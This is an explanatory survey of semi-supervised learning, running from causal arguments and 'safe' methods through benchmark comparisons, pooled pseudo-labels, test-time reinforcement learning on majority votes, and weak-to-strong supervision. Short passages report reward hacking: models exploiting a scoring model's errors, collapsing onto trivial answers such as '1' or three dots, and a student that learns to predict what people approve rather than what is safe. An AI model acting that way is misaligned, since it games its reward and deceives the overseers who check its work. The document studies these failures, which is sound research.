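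### Does the label cause the input?

Schölkopf and colleagues argued in 2012 that the direction of cause and effect determines whether the input distribution p(x) is informative about p(y|x). Their argument, as Mey and Loog explain, assumes that the distribution of a cause is independent of the mechanism that turns it into an effect. Under this assumption, p(x) contains no information about p(y|x) when the input causes the label. If the label causes the input, p(x) depends on both the label frequencies and the mechanism, so it can be informative.

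For example, an infection causes fever, so patients' temperatures may form two groups, which a learner can find without any diagnoses. But if the input is the dose of a drug and the label is whether the patient recovers, the distribution of doses reflects how doctors prescribe and doesn't show which doses work. Castelli and Cover's model is like the fever example, since it draws the class first and then an input from that class.

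The independence assumption can fail. If doctors tend to choose doses that work, the most common doses carry information about recovery. Many inputs also combine causes and effects of the label. A medical record may list smoking, which can cause a lung disease, and a cough, which the disease causes. Mey and Loog describe a method by von Kügelgen and colleagues that uses unlabeled data only for the effects.

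Unlabeled data can also help when the input causes the label, because the risk is an average over inputs. Suppose we know from unlabeled data that half of all emails are short, but a labeled sample contains 30 short emails and 10 long ones. A method by Sokolovska and colleagues corrects the imbalance by giving each long email three times the weight of a short one. With enough labels, this works at least as well as ordinary training, but it works better only if the model is wrong, because ordinary maximum likelihood is already as efficient as possible for a correct model.

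Unlabeled data also isn't guaranteed to help when the classes cause the inputs. That could well be the case in the example with groups at 0, 3 and 8, and unlabeled data would still raise the error to 25%.

### Methods meant never to do worse

Keeping the supervised solution available offers some protection. In Balcan and Blum's framework, a learner can rank the rules in two lists, one ordered in advance and the other by compatibility, and alternate between them. This at most doubles the position of the true rule on whichever list ranks it higher. With ε = 5%, doubling the position adds (ln 2)/0.05, or about 14, to the sufficient number of labels. The protection applies to this bound, so the error on a given dataset may still be higher than with supervised learning.

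Another option is to use labeled validation examples to decide how much to rely on the unlabeled data. Azizyan and colleagues analyzed a method in which a parameter α controls this, with α = 0 giving ordinary supervised learning. Choosing α by validation adds a term on the order of ln(n)/n to the error bound, which is small only when labels are plentiful. Mey and Loog conjecture that testing an assumption directly would probably take as many labels as learning a good classifier without it.

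A method by Li and Zhou, S4VM, instead prepares for several possible answers. It finds a few different low-density boundaries and assumes that one of them labels all the unlabeled examples correctly. It then chooses the labeling with the best worst-case result compared with a supervised support vector machine. Suppose labeling A differs from the supervised labels on ten examples and labeling B on six, with four examples in common. The table shows how many more correct labels each choice would give than the supervised classifier:

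| Choice | If A is correct | If B is correct | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −2 | −2 |
| B | +2 | +6 | +2 |
| Supervised labels | 0 | 0 | 0 |

S4VM would choose B, which is better than the supervised labels whether A or B is correct. But the guarantee no longer holds if neither is correct. For instance, if the supervised labels were correct, B would add six mistakes.

Loog's method guarantees that using unlabeled examples won't lower a generative model's likelihood on the whole dataset, compared with the supervised model. It needs no assumption about the data. The method considers every possible labeling of the unlabeled examples and chooses the model whose worst-case gain in likelihood over the supervised model is largest. Keeping the supervised model always gives a gain of zero, so the chosen model's gain can't be negative, whatever the true labels are. For some kinds of model,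 the gain is almost certain to be above zero.

However, a model can have a higher likelihood and lower accuracy than another. Suppose one binary classifier assigns probabilities of 0.51 and 0.51 to the correct labels of two examples, and another assigns 0.99 and 0.49. The second has the higher likelihood, but it gets one example wrong while the first gets both right.

Krijthe and Loog showed in 2018 that this approach does not extend to a large class of models that predict labels without modeling the inputs. Under mild conditions, if such a model differs from the supervised one, it has a higher loss under some possible labeling of the unlabeled examples. For example, if unlabeled data raise an email's spam probability from 0.7 to 0.8 and the email is genuine, the loss on that email rises from 1.20 to 1.61. A generative model can avoid this limit because its likelihood also includes p(x),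 and the learner can measure how well the model fits p(x) without labels.

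## Do the gains hold in realistic tests and with pretrained models?

How much unlabeled data seem to help depends on the baseline. A semi-supervised method can look good because researchers compared it with a supervised model that they had barely tuned. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, therefore trained the same type of network with each method and gave every method, including the supervised baseline, 1,000 trials of automatic tuning. The test errors were as follows:

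| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 20.3% | 12.8% |
| Pseudo-labels with a threshold | 17.8% | 7.6% |
| Π-model | 16.4% | 7.2% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.9% | 5.7% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| The same, with entropy minimization | 13.1% | 5.4% |

Unlabeled images helped every method, but by less than earlier papers had reported. In Laine and Aila's experiments, the Π-model reduced the error on CIFAR-10 by 22.5 percentage points, compared with 3.9 here. Of the 18.6-point difference, 14.6 points come from the better baseline and 4.0 from the Π-model's higher error.

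Oliver and colleagues also trained a larger, heavily regularized network on only the 4,000 labeled images. Its error was 13.4%, close to that of the best semi-supervised method. This shows that the choice of network can matter as much as the choice of method, but not that unlabeled images are useless, because the two results come from different networks.

Transfer learning did better still. A network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs and then trained on the 4,000 labeled images had an error of 12.1%. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 share many classes, but removing 252 similar classes from ImageNet raised the error only to 12.9%. Transfer from ImageNet to house numbers did not work convincingly, so the two tasks have to be related.

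FixMatch later answered the objection about baselines by clearly beating a supervised network that used the same strong augmentation.

### Unlabeled images from other classes

Researchers usually create a semi-supervised test by hiding most of the labels in a labeled dataset, so every unlabeled image belongs to one of the classes. Real unlabeled collections can include images that belong to none of them. Oliver and colleagues give the example of a program that must recognize ten people and has a large collection of unlabeled faces, hardly any of which belong to those ten.

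To test this, they trained networks to distinguish CIFAR-10's six animal classes, with 400 labels per class. They drew the unlabeled images from four classes and varied how many of those four were among the six animals. When enough of the unlabeled images came from other classes, such as vehicles, the semi-supervised methods could do worse than training on the labeled images alone. They did not retune the methods for this test, so better settings might have reduced the harm.

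*RealMix* (Nair, 2019) presented a method designed for mismatched labeled and unlabeled data and reported that it beat the supervised baseline even when the two sets of images differed substantially.

### What 100 validation labels can show

Researchers choose settings such as the learning rate by comparing results on a validation set of labeled examples kept out of training. The standard SVHN test with 1,000 training labels has a validation set of roughly 7,000, so a method said to need 1,000 labels has used about 8,000. A practitioner who had 8,000 labels would train on most of them, and might keep 100 for validation if there were only 1,000 in total.

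Suppose a model classifies 85 of 100 validation examples correctly. The standard error of this estimate is √(0.85 × 0.15/100) = 3.6 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between 78% and 92%. The CIFAR-10 accuracies of all five semi-supervised methods in the table above fall within that range.

Testing two methods on the same examples helps in comparing them, because examples that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. If method A alone is right on 6% of examples and method B alone is right on 4%, method A is two percentage points more accurate. That is about the gap between virtual adversarial training and Mean Teacher on CIFAR-10.

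| Validation labels | 95% margin for one method's accuracy | 95% margin for the difference | Chance that the worse method scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.0 points | ±6.2 points | 21% |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 points | ±2.0 points | 2% |
| 10,000 | ±0.7 points | ±0.6 points | Almost 0% |

With 100 labels, the worse method would win about one comparison in five, and the two would tie in another one in ten.

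Oliver and colleagues calculate that estimating an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 labels. This estimate is cautious because their formula covers every possible error rate. For an error near 15%, about 4,900 labels are enough, which is still more than either training set contained. They also tried random validation sets of 100 house numbers and could not reliably tell the methods apart, even when comparing them on the same images.

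Tuning on a small validation set also inflates measured accuracy. If 20 settings are all 85% accurate and their measured accuracies vary independently, the highest score on 100 examples will be about 91%. The setting with that score is no better than the others, and the score overstates its accuracy by about six points.

### Fifteen tasks in images, text and audio

*USB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to 14 semi-supervised methods and 15 classification tasks, five each for images, text and audio. Every model had already learned general features from other data (pretraining) and was then trained further on the task (fine-tuning). The text model was BERT, and the audio models were pretrained on speech recordings.

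The table shows test errors for some of the settings with the fewest labels. SimMatch is a successor to FixMatch that also trains on similarities between examples and corrects uneven class predictions.

| Task | Labels | Labeled only | Π-model | FixMatch | SimMatch | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 35.6% | 36.2% | 30.5% | 23.3% | 8.4% |
| Satellite images | 20 | 27.1% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 6.9% | 0.9% |
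| Medical images of tissue | 80 | 59.9% | 56.8% | 56.0% | 57.9% | 29.2% |
| Film reviews | 20 | 20.6% | 49.0% | 8.2% | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| News topics | 40 | 15.0% | 46.8% | 22.8% | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Spoken keywords | 50 | 6.8% | 64.4% | 4.8% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Music genres | 100 | 52.2% | 74.1% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 6.0% |

Unlabeled data can still help a pretrained model. With 20 labeled film reviews, SimMatch came within 1.4 points of a model trained on all the labels. But the gain was small for tissue images, and on news topics FixMatch did clearly worse than training on the labeled data alone.

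Older methods were much less reliable. The Π-model had a higher error than labeled-only training in 18 of the 28 combinations of task and number of labels, and Mean Teacher did in 14. FixMatch did in two, once by less than 0.1 points, and SimMatch in none. Most of the failures were in text and audio, so success on photographs is weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere. The evidence on speech is also narrow, since recognizing one of ten keywords is much easier than transcribing a conversation.

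The benchmark still has the problem of validation labels. The film-review test has 20 training labels and 2,000 validation labels, and a product-review test has 250 and 25,000. The image tasks have no validation set, and Wang and colleagues report the best result from any point in training. Someone with only 20 labels could not choose the stopping point that way, so the errors in the table are probably too low.

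### Large pretrained vision models

By 2025, pretrained vision models had made some standard tests too easy. A linear classifier trained on the unchanged features of one such model, DINOv2, was 91.7% accurate on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, therefore chose six harder tasks: recognizing textures, recognizing scenes, identifying land use in aerial images, grading eye disease, counting objects, and judging distance in driving scenes. They tested each task with two numbers of labels, which ranged from one to 80 per class across the six tasks.

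They used DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled images, and CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. Besides fine-tuning every weight, they tried two methods that leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition. LoRA adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large weight matrix. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, this can mean training 6,144 new weights instead of the original 589,824. AdaptFormer inserts small modules into the network.

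To avoid using hidden labels for tuning, Zhang and colleagues chose settings with seven measures that need no labels, such as how well a model's predictions match the clusters in its features. The chosen settings were on average 2.6 points less accurate than the best available ones, compared with 8.9 points for a random choice. (Several of the measures did almost as well alone, at 2.8 points.)

The table shows accuracy averaged over the 12 settings. SoftMatch replaces FixMatch's fixed threshold with gradual weights. The last three rows show versions of self-training.

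| Method | CLIP, LoRA | CLIP, AdaptFormer | DINOv2, LoRA | DINOv2, AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 55.7% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 51.6% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 53.7% | 47.6% | 47.7% |
| SoftMatch | 59.7% | 56.3% | 50.2% | 48.5% |
| Pseudo-labels from one model | 54.7% | 56.7% | 52.9% | 52.5% |
| Pooled from two fine-tuning methods | 59.3% | 59.7% | 56.7% | 58.0% |
| Pooled from both models and both methods | 60.5% | 61.0% | 61.2% | 61.5% |

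On average, FixMatch was less accurate than labeled-only training in all four columns. SoftMatch was more accurate with CLIP and less accurate with DINOv2, but results varied widely between tasks. With CLIP and LoRA, SoftMatch raised accuracy from 59.5% to 78.7% on aerial images with one label per class, but lowered it from 60.1% to 42.9% on driving scenes with five labels per class.

The comparison probably favors labeled-only training. With LoRA, its search ranges allowed 24 combinations of settings, compared with three for the semi-supervised methods, which otherwise used default values. The extra tuning could matter a great deal. On driving scenes with ten labels per class, labeled-only DINOv2 reached 71.7% accuracy with the full search, but 54.0% in another test that fixed the size of LoRA's matrices. But even the lower figure was well above SoftMatch's 27.9%, so unequal tuning is unlikely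 to explain every failure.

Even with a better starting point, the labeled-only model, SoftMatch reduced accuracy in that second test from 54.0% to 50.1% on driving scenes and from 68.4% to 63.5% on textures.

### Pooling pseudo-labels from several models

Zhang and colleagues obtained better results by combining the predictions of models that make different mistakes, much as tri-training does. Their method works as follows:

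1. Fine-tune CLIP and DINOv2 on the labeled images, each once with LoRA and once with AdaptFormer.
2. Have each of the four models vote for one class for every unlabeled image.
3. Use the shares of the votes as a soft pseudo-label. If three models vote for "forest" and one for "meadow", the target is 0.75 and 0.25.
4. Return to one of the original pretrained models and fine-tune it on all the pseudo-labels, without a confidence threshold.

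Counting votes prevents the most confident model from dominating. Suppose one model gives "meadow" a probability of 0.99, while two others each give "forest" 0.6 and "meadow" 0.4. Averaging gives "meadow" about 0.60, so it would be chosen, but "forest" wins the vote two to one. Voting worked better than averaging probabilities in the tests.

Training on pseudo-labels pooled from all four models raised average accuracy by 4.8 to 9.9 points over labeled-only training. Pseudo-labels from a single model changed it by between −3.1 and +1.1 points, so most of the gain came from pooling. Part of the gain came from transferring knowledge between pretrained models. On aerial images with one label per class, labeled-only training with LoRA reached 59.5% with CLIP and 48.6% with DINOv2, and the pooled labels raised DINOv2 to 66.0%. The main results omit a useful baseline, the combined vote of the four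 labeled-only models, which needs no second round of training but requires running all four models.

Pooling can also hurt if one model is much better than the others. On driving scenes with ten labels per class, pooling lowered DINOv2 with LoRA from 71.7% to 63.7%. On the texture task, each added model helped less, and Zhang and colleagues recommend pooling about two to four models.

### Follow-up work in vision and language

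Later work has mostly proposed new methods instead of repeating the comparison. In *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single LoRA addition is too small to learn from both reliable and unreliable pseudo-labels without interference. They train separate additions for high-, medium- and low-confidence images, and use only the high-confidence one to make predictions after training. The less reliable images can affect those predictions only through the classification layer that all three additions share.

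*Enhancing Semi-Supervised Learning with Zero-Shot Pseudolabels* addresses a related risk of using a large pretrained model to label images or texts without task-specific training. Relying uncritically on these labels can reduce accuracy if the model is unreliable or the task is unlike its training data.

*Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (2025) tested semi-supervised methods for detecting harmful prompts and responses. With 200 labels, adding unlabeled examples improved detection of harmful prompts by 4–5% on every dataset. With 2,000 labels, the score on one dataset was 85.6%, only 1.4% below a model trained on all the labels. On another dataset, unlabeled data did not seem to help once more labels were available. The choice of augmentation again made a large difference, with paraphrases from a language model beating back-translation by up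 to 10%.

*TraPO* (2025) reports that training on 4,000 labeled and 16,000 unlabeled reasoning problems gave better results than training on 45,000 labeled ones. The method uses progress on the labeled problems to decide which unlabeled ones to trust. This selection worked poorly when training on the labeled problems brought little improvement.

### A comparison to run before adding unlabeled data

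A practitioner can find out whether unlabeled data help on a particular task with the following comparison:

1. Inspect a random sample of the unlabeled data and estimate how much of it belongs to none of the classes.
2. Fine-tune a suitable pretrained model on the labeled examples alone, both fully and with a small addition such as LoRA.
3. Train the same pretrained model with a semi-supervised method, and try as many settings as for the baseline. If several pretrained models are available, test pooled pseudo-labels and the plain vote as well.
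4. Count every label used for tuning as part of the budget, and let the baseline train on any labels that it does not need for validation.
5. Repeat the comparison with several random choices of labeled examples.
6. Compare the final models on new examples that played no part in training or tuning.

The last step, like comparing a student with its teacher, requires labels only for examples on which the two models disagree. If methods A and B above disagree only on the 10% of examples where exactly one is right, labeling 100 random disagreements gives a margin of error of about ±1.9 points on the difference in accuracy. Labeling 100 random examples gives ±6.2. The chance of picking the worse model falls from 21% with random examples to about 2% with disagreements.

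If the semi-supervised model wins, it should also be compared with a baseline trained on more labels. The time spent collecting unlabeled data and tuning the method could have gone into labeling, so the baseline should get as many extra labels as could have been produced in that time.

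## What happens when a language model trains on its own majority answers?

Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) in 2025 to train a language model on questions that come without correct answers. The method works as follows:

1. Sample many solutions to a question, for example 32, and extract the final answer from each.
2. Take the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label.
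3. Give a reward of 1 to every solution that ends in this answer and 0 to the rest. This is the majority-vote reward.
4. Update the model to make the rewarded solutions more likely, and take a new vote whenever the question comes up again.

This is self-training with hard pseudo-labels. Steps 1 and 2 label the unlabeled examples, and steps 3 and 4 retrain the model. There is no labeled set, so the model's ability to answer some questions correctly must come from its earlier training. There is also no confidence threshold, so even a narrow majority produces a label. The update applies to the whole solution, so the model also learns the reasoning that led to the winning answer.

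A common update rule, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the average reward for a question from each solution's reward. If five of eight solutions end in "12", those five earn a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0, so the average is 0.625. Each of the five then gets a weight of 0.375 and each of the other three gets −0.625, which makes the five more likely and the three less likely. GRPO usually also divides these weights by their standard deviation. If all eight solutions agree, every weight is zero and the question has no effect.

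### Gains on mathematics tests

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) summarizes the original TTRL results. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 64 solutions from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, a single solution was on average more accurate than the 64-solution vote had been before training, so the model did more than learn to reproduce its original votes.

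The same model's average score on three mathematics tests rose from 35.3% to 65.0%, while a version trained with correct answers scored 62.0%. The comparison gave TTRL an advantage because it trained on the test questions, although without their answers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ran TTRL on five small models. The table shows the average accuracy of 32 solutions before and at the end of training:

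| Model | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8% → collapse | 22.0% → 33.6% | 50.7% → 62.3% | 39.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4% → 3.3% | 34.3% → 44.8% | 63.5% → 70.9% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1% → 17.4% | 43.1% → 52.7% | 74.0% → 79.5% | 72.4% → 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0% → 15.2% | 46.8% → 53.7% | 73.2% → 77.9% | 55.2% → 65.9% |
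| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3% → collapse | 18.5% → 29.9% | 40.3% → 57.4% | 43.5% → collapse |

Every model improved on AMC and MATH-500. On AIME 2025, the two models that collapsed had started with almost no correct answers. But Llama also collapsed on MMLU-Pro, where it had started at 43.5%, so a weak start is not the only cause.

Higher average accuracy can also come with less varied solutions. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on its own majority answers to MATH-500 problems. Its average accuracy rose from 44.4% to 52.5%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts fell from 65.0% to 57.8%.

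### Two sources of voting error

Wang and colleagues divide the error of a majority vote into two parts. Population-majority bias occurs when a wrong answer would win even with unlimited samples. Finite-sample variation occurs when the winner among the samples drawn differs from the answer that would win with unlimited samples.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each solution is right with probability p, independently of the others. For an odd number of samples m, the probability that the vote is wrong is

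Σ C(m, k) · pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to (m − 1)/2,

where k is the number of correct solutions and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m samples.

| Samples | Vote error, p = 0.6 | Vote error, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 9 | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| 33 | 12.1% | 87.9% |
| 101 | 2.1% | 97.9% |

With 33 samples, the vote differs from the population majority 12.1% of the time in both columns. These cases are the vote's errors when p = 0.6, but its only correct answers when p = 0.4. More samples make them rarer.

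If 70% of questions are of the first kind and 30% of the second, the average error is 46% with one sample, 34.8% with 33 and 30.8% with 101. It can't fall below 30%, the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is wrong. Identifying these questions requires outside information.

The two-answer assumption matters because, on a question with many possible answers, the right one can win with 40% of the samples if no wrong answer has more than 10%. On such a question, a wrong answer wins only if many solutions make the same mistake.

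Wang and colleagues found in tests on AMC that training became steadier as they increased the number of samples from 16 to 32 and then 64. Ye and colleagues tested a modified version of vote training and found that more samples brought no clear gain in final accuracy. The average score on nine benchmarks was 34.4% with eight samples, 34.7% with 16 and 34.4% with 64, although each step took five times as long with 64 samples as with eight.

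### A model that answers "1" to everything

Shafayat and colleagues reported in 2025 that majority-vote training can improve a model at first and then make it collapse. The outcome varied between models. Wilson and colleagues read approximate MATH-500 scores from a chart. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 78% whether it was trained on majority votes or correct answers, while Qwen3-14B-Base scored about 71% with majority votes and 86.5% with correct answers.

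Ye and colleagues followed one collapse in detail. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight solutions per problem. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to almost every problem. The remaining accuracy came from the about 2.4% of problems whose answer is 1.

The reasoning could still be correct. One problem asked for the sum of the positions of a graph's two vertical asymptotes. The model correctly calculated −2/3 − 1 = −5/3, then gave "1" as its final answer.

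Ye and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model using the same parameters for all questions. If "1" wins the majority vote on a few questions, the update makes it slightly more likely as the final answer to other questions too. It then wins more votes, which makes it even more likely. Once all eight solutions agree on every question, the GRPO weights are zero, so nothing moves the model away from "1".

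Training also penalized the model for moving away from the original model, but this penalty adds up over the words of a solution. Changing only the final answer therefore adds little to the penalty compared with changing hundreds of words of reasoning. In the experiments, the model's answers moved away from the original much faster than its reasoning did.

Their remedy is to exclude the final answer from the update, so that the reward changes only the reasoning before it. They also reward each answer in proportion to its share of the votes, and add votes by having the model compare pairs of its solutions. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the method averaged 35.2% across nine benchmarks, compared with 32.6% for majority voting and 35.6% for training with correct answers. Training stayed stable when the final answer received a quarter of the normal update, but collapsed quickly when it received three quarters.

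A stronger model delayed the problem but did not remove it. With majority voting, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%. With the remedy, accuracy ended at 80.3%.

### How wrong votes can improve a model

A model that trains on its own majority answers can learn to solve problems on which its majority was wrong. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes and tested it on 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, none of which were in the training run. The original model's majority was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the trained model's majority was right on 13 of those 66 and wrong on three of the other 68.

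Their explanation is that each update combines many questions. They used 256 questions per step. When they measured batches of 64 or more, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. For 76 questions in the first batch whose majority answer was wrong, the combined update still made correct answers more likely in 82% of cases.

They compare the update from majority votes, U(vote), with the update that correct answers would have given, U(correct):

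U(vote) = (1 − β) · U(correct) + M,

where M is at right angles to U(correct). The number β measures shrinkage, the part of the correct update that is lost. The length of M measures misdirection. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, so it slows training without changing its direction.

For example, suppose 70 out of 100 questions have correct labels, and each of these adds a push of 1 in a shared useful direction. The other 30 have wrong labels, and each adds a push of 3 at right angles to the useful direction. The useful pushes add up to 70. If the wrong pushes point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their combined length is 3 × √30 ≈ 16. If they all point the same way, their combined length is 90.

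| Questions in the batch | Angle from the correct update, unrelated errors | Angle from the correct update, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37° | 52° |
| 100 | 13° | 52° |
| 1,000 | 4° | 52° |

A larger batch therefore removes the effect of unrelated errors, however common they are, but leaves the effect of shared errors unchanged.

To find out which case applies, Wilson and colleagues measured the average cosine between different questions' contributions to the update. For correct answers on questions with a correct majority, it was 0.022, which is small but adds up over a batch. For the errors from majority voting, it was at most 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, the combined update was 14° away from the correct one.

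Two updates computed from correct answers still differ if they use different questions. Wilson and colleagues corrected for this to estimate the cosine between the update from majority answers and the update from correct answers in an unlimited batch. The estimates for five models were between 0.997 and 1.013, where 1 means the same direction and values above 1 are due to estimation error. For the Llama models, the margins of error were wide enough to allow a true value of about 0.93.

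### Random and rule-based flips

Wilson and colleagues then deliberately introduced errors by flipping a share of the correct rewards for the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base solutions, from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. In one version they chose the rewards at random, and in the other they flipped those of the longest correct and shortest incorrect solutions.

| Share of rewards flipped, approximately | Cosine with the correct update, random flips | Cosine with the correct update, flips by length |
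|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping each reward r with probability ε changes its expected value to (1 − 2ε)r + ε. The constant ε disappears when GRPO subtracts the average reward, so the expected update keeps its direction and shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. With 30% random flips, the update keeps 40% of its size. The length rule favors shorter solutions on every question, correct or not, so its errors add up. At a 30% error rate, its update points slightly away from the correct one.

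Majority-vote rewards and rewards based on correct answers moved the model in similar directions at each step but produced different final models. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a vote among 64 solutions on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with correct answers. In an earlier comparison at step 10, doubling the batch size did not close the gap.

Wilson and colleagues also note several limitations. They trained only one model, from the Qwen family, whose models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. They did two runs per reward, with at most 26 steps. Their gradient measurements ignore how the optimizer rescales each update. The errors were partly related from one step to the next, so they accumulated slightly faster than random errors would.

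### When errors become shared

The two accounts are compatible if the errors change during training. Wilson and colleagues studied the first 20 steps, when the wrong majority answers mostly differed from question to question. In the collapse that Ye and colleagues describe, the wrong majority answer was "1" on nearly every question, and a larger batch can't remove an error shared in this way.

The shorter experiment showed early signs of this change. The gap between the majority-vote reward and actual accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in the model trained on votes, but stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 in the model trained with correct answers. Ye and colleagues trained for about 350 steps with a learning rate three times as high, so small shared errors had more opportunity to accumulate. But neither group measured how the directions of errors changed during a collapse, so this explanation is untested.

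Batch size and repetition may matter too. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared part of the correct update begins to dominate at about 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues trained for 240 passes over the 30 questions of AIME 2025, in batches of 24. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the pseudo-labels were nearly all wrong throughout training, while agreement between solutions rose toward 100%. With so few correct votes, almost nothing outweighed the errors, and each pass could reinforce them.

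### Abstention, second views and confidence

Abstention means giving no label when the vote is close. In the 33-sample example, if the winner needs at least 22 votes, about 28% of questions get a label. Among the labeled questions, the error rate falls from 12.1% to 0.6% for p = 0.6, but rises from 87.9% to 99.4% for p = 0.4. With the 70:30 mix, the overall error rate falls from 34.8% to 30.3%. Abstention adds no outside information, so it mainly removes sampling errors. It would help more if wrong majorities were usually narrower than correct ones.

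Wang and colleagues tested a milder version, PC-Dr.DPO, which makes more cautious updates when the majority is weak. With this adjustment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 45.8% accuracy on AMC and 73.3% on MATH-500, compared with 42.0% and 72.3% without it. The method also stores solutions from questions on which all samples agreed, and trains on them again if a later vote gives a different answer. This preserves earlier progress, but it would also preserve a wrong answer if all samples had agreed on it.

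Co-Reward uses a rephrased question as a second view. The majority answer to the original question becomes the pseudo-label for the rephrased one, and vice versa, as in co-training. This can expose answers that depend on the wording. But the same model answers both versions, and both contain the same facts, so a systematic mathematical error will usually affect both answers. The method uses the fact that the two questions have the same answer, but rephrasing provides no outside evidence about what that answer is.

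Other methods reward confidence instead of agreement. RENT rewards low entropy, as entropy minimization does in classifiers, and adds no outside information either. Wang and colleagues compared these methods on five models and six tests, which gives 30 combinations:

| Method | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell | Training collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL (majority vote) | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Co-Reward (rephrased question) | 22 | 5 | 3 |
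| RENT (low entropy) | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| PC-Dr.DPO (adjusted updates) | 27 | 1 | 2 |

Entropy rewards look better in the experiments by Ye and colleagues than in those by Wang and colleagues. In Ye's experiments, they slightly beat majority voting on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with 33.5% accuracy against 32.6%. The difference between the studies may come from when each group measured accuracy. For methods that later collapsed, Ye and colleagues used a labeled validation set to choose the best point in training, while Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at the end of training.

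On a writing task, the entropy reward led a model to answer nearly every prompt with just three dots. This answer has very low entropy because the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token at each step.

Wilson and colleagues found that rewards for confidence tend to favor the same kind of solution on every question, so their errors are partly shared across questions. For one such reward, adjusted for solution length, the estimated cosine similarity between its update and the correct update was 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but 0.76 to 0.79 on the Llama models.

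### Checks from outside the model

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rewards based on agreement among the model's own answers or on its certainty from rewards that depend on an environment, such as the result of running a program or the decision of a proof checker. Environment rewards add outside information because they do not depend on how often the model gives an answer.

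Suppose 40 of 100 solutions are right and 60 reach the same wrong answer. If a calculator finds errors in half of the wrong solutions and none of the right ones, removing the solutions with errors changes the vote to 40 to 30 in favor of the right answer. More samples from the same model could not have changed the majority in this way. But the calculator can only check what the model enters, so if the model turns the question into the wrong equation, the calculator may confirm a correct solution to that equation.

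A separately trained scoring model also adds outside information, but the model in training may learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes. Ye and colleagues tried three such scoring models, which score the reasoning instead of the final answer. With each one, accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2% within 40 steps.

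## Which lessons hold when people cannot check the labels?

Calculators and proof checkers can test only some answers. If a model writes a million lines of code, people may have to judge whether the code is safe, and they may miss the same kind of flaw every time. Suppose people label 1,000 programs and wrongly approve 100 with a flaw too subtle for them to notice. One student learns to recognize safe code, and another learns to predict what people will approve:

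| | Recognizes safe code | Predicts approval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's labels | 90% | 100% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 90% |

In ordinary semi-supervised learning, the labeled set is small but correct. When people cannot check the labels, there may be no trusted labels, and the errors are systematic. Using a validation set labeled by the same people would therefore lead to choosing the wrong student model, even if the set were larger.

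### Weak models in place of people

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem by using small language models in place of human supervisors:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a larger model on these weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels to measure what it can achieve.

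The share of the performance gap recovered is

(student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the accuracy from step 3. If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the computation used to pretrain them varied by a factor of about ten million. The tasks were 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

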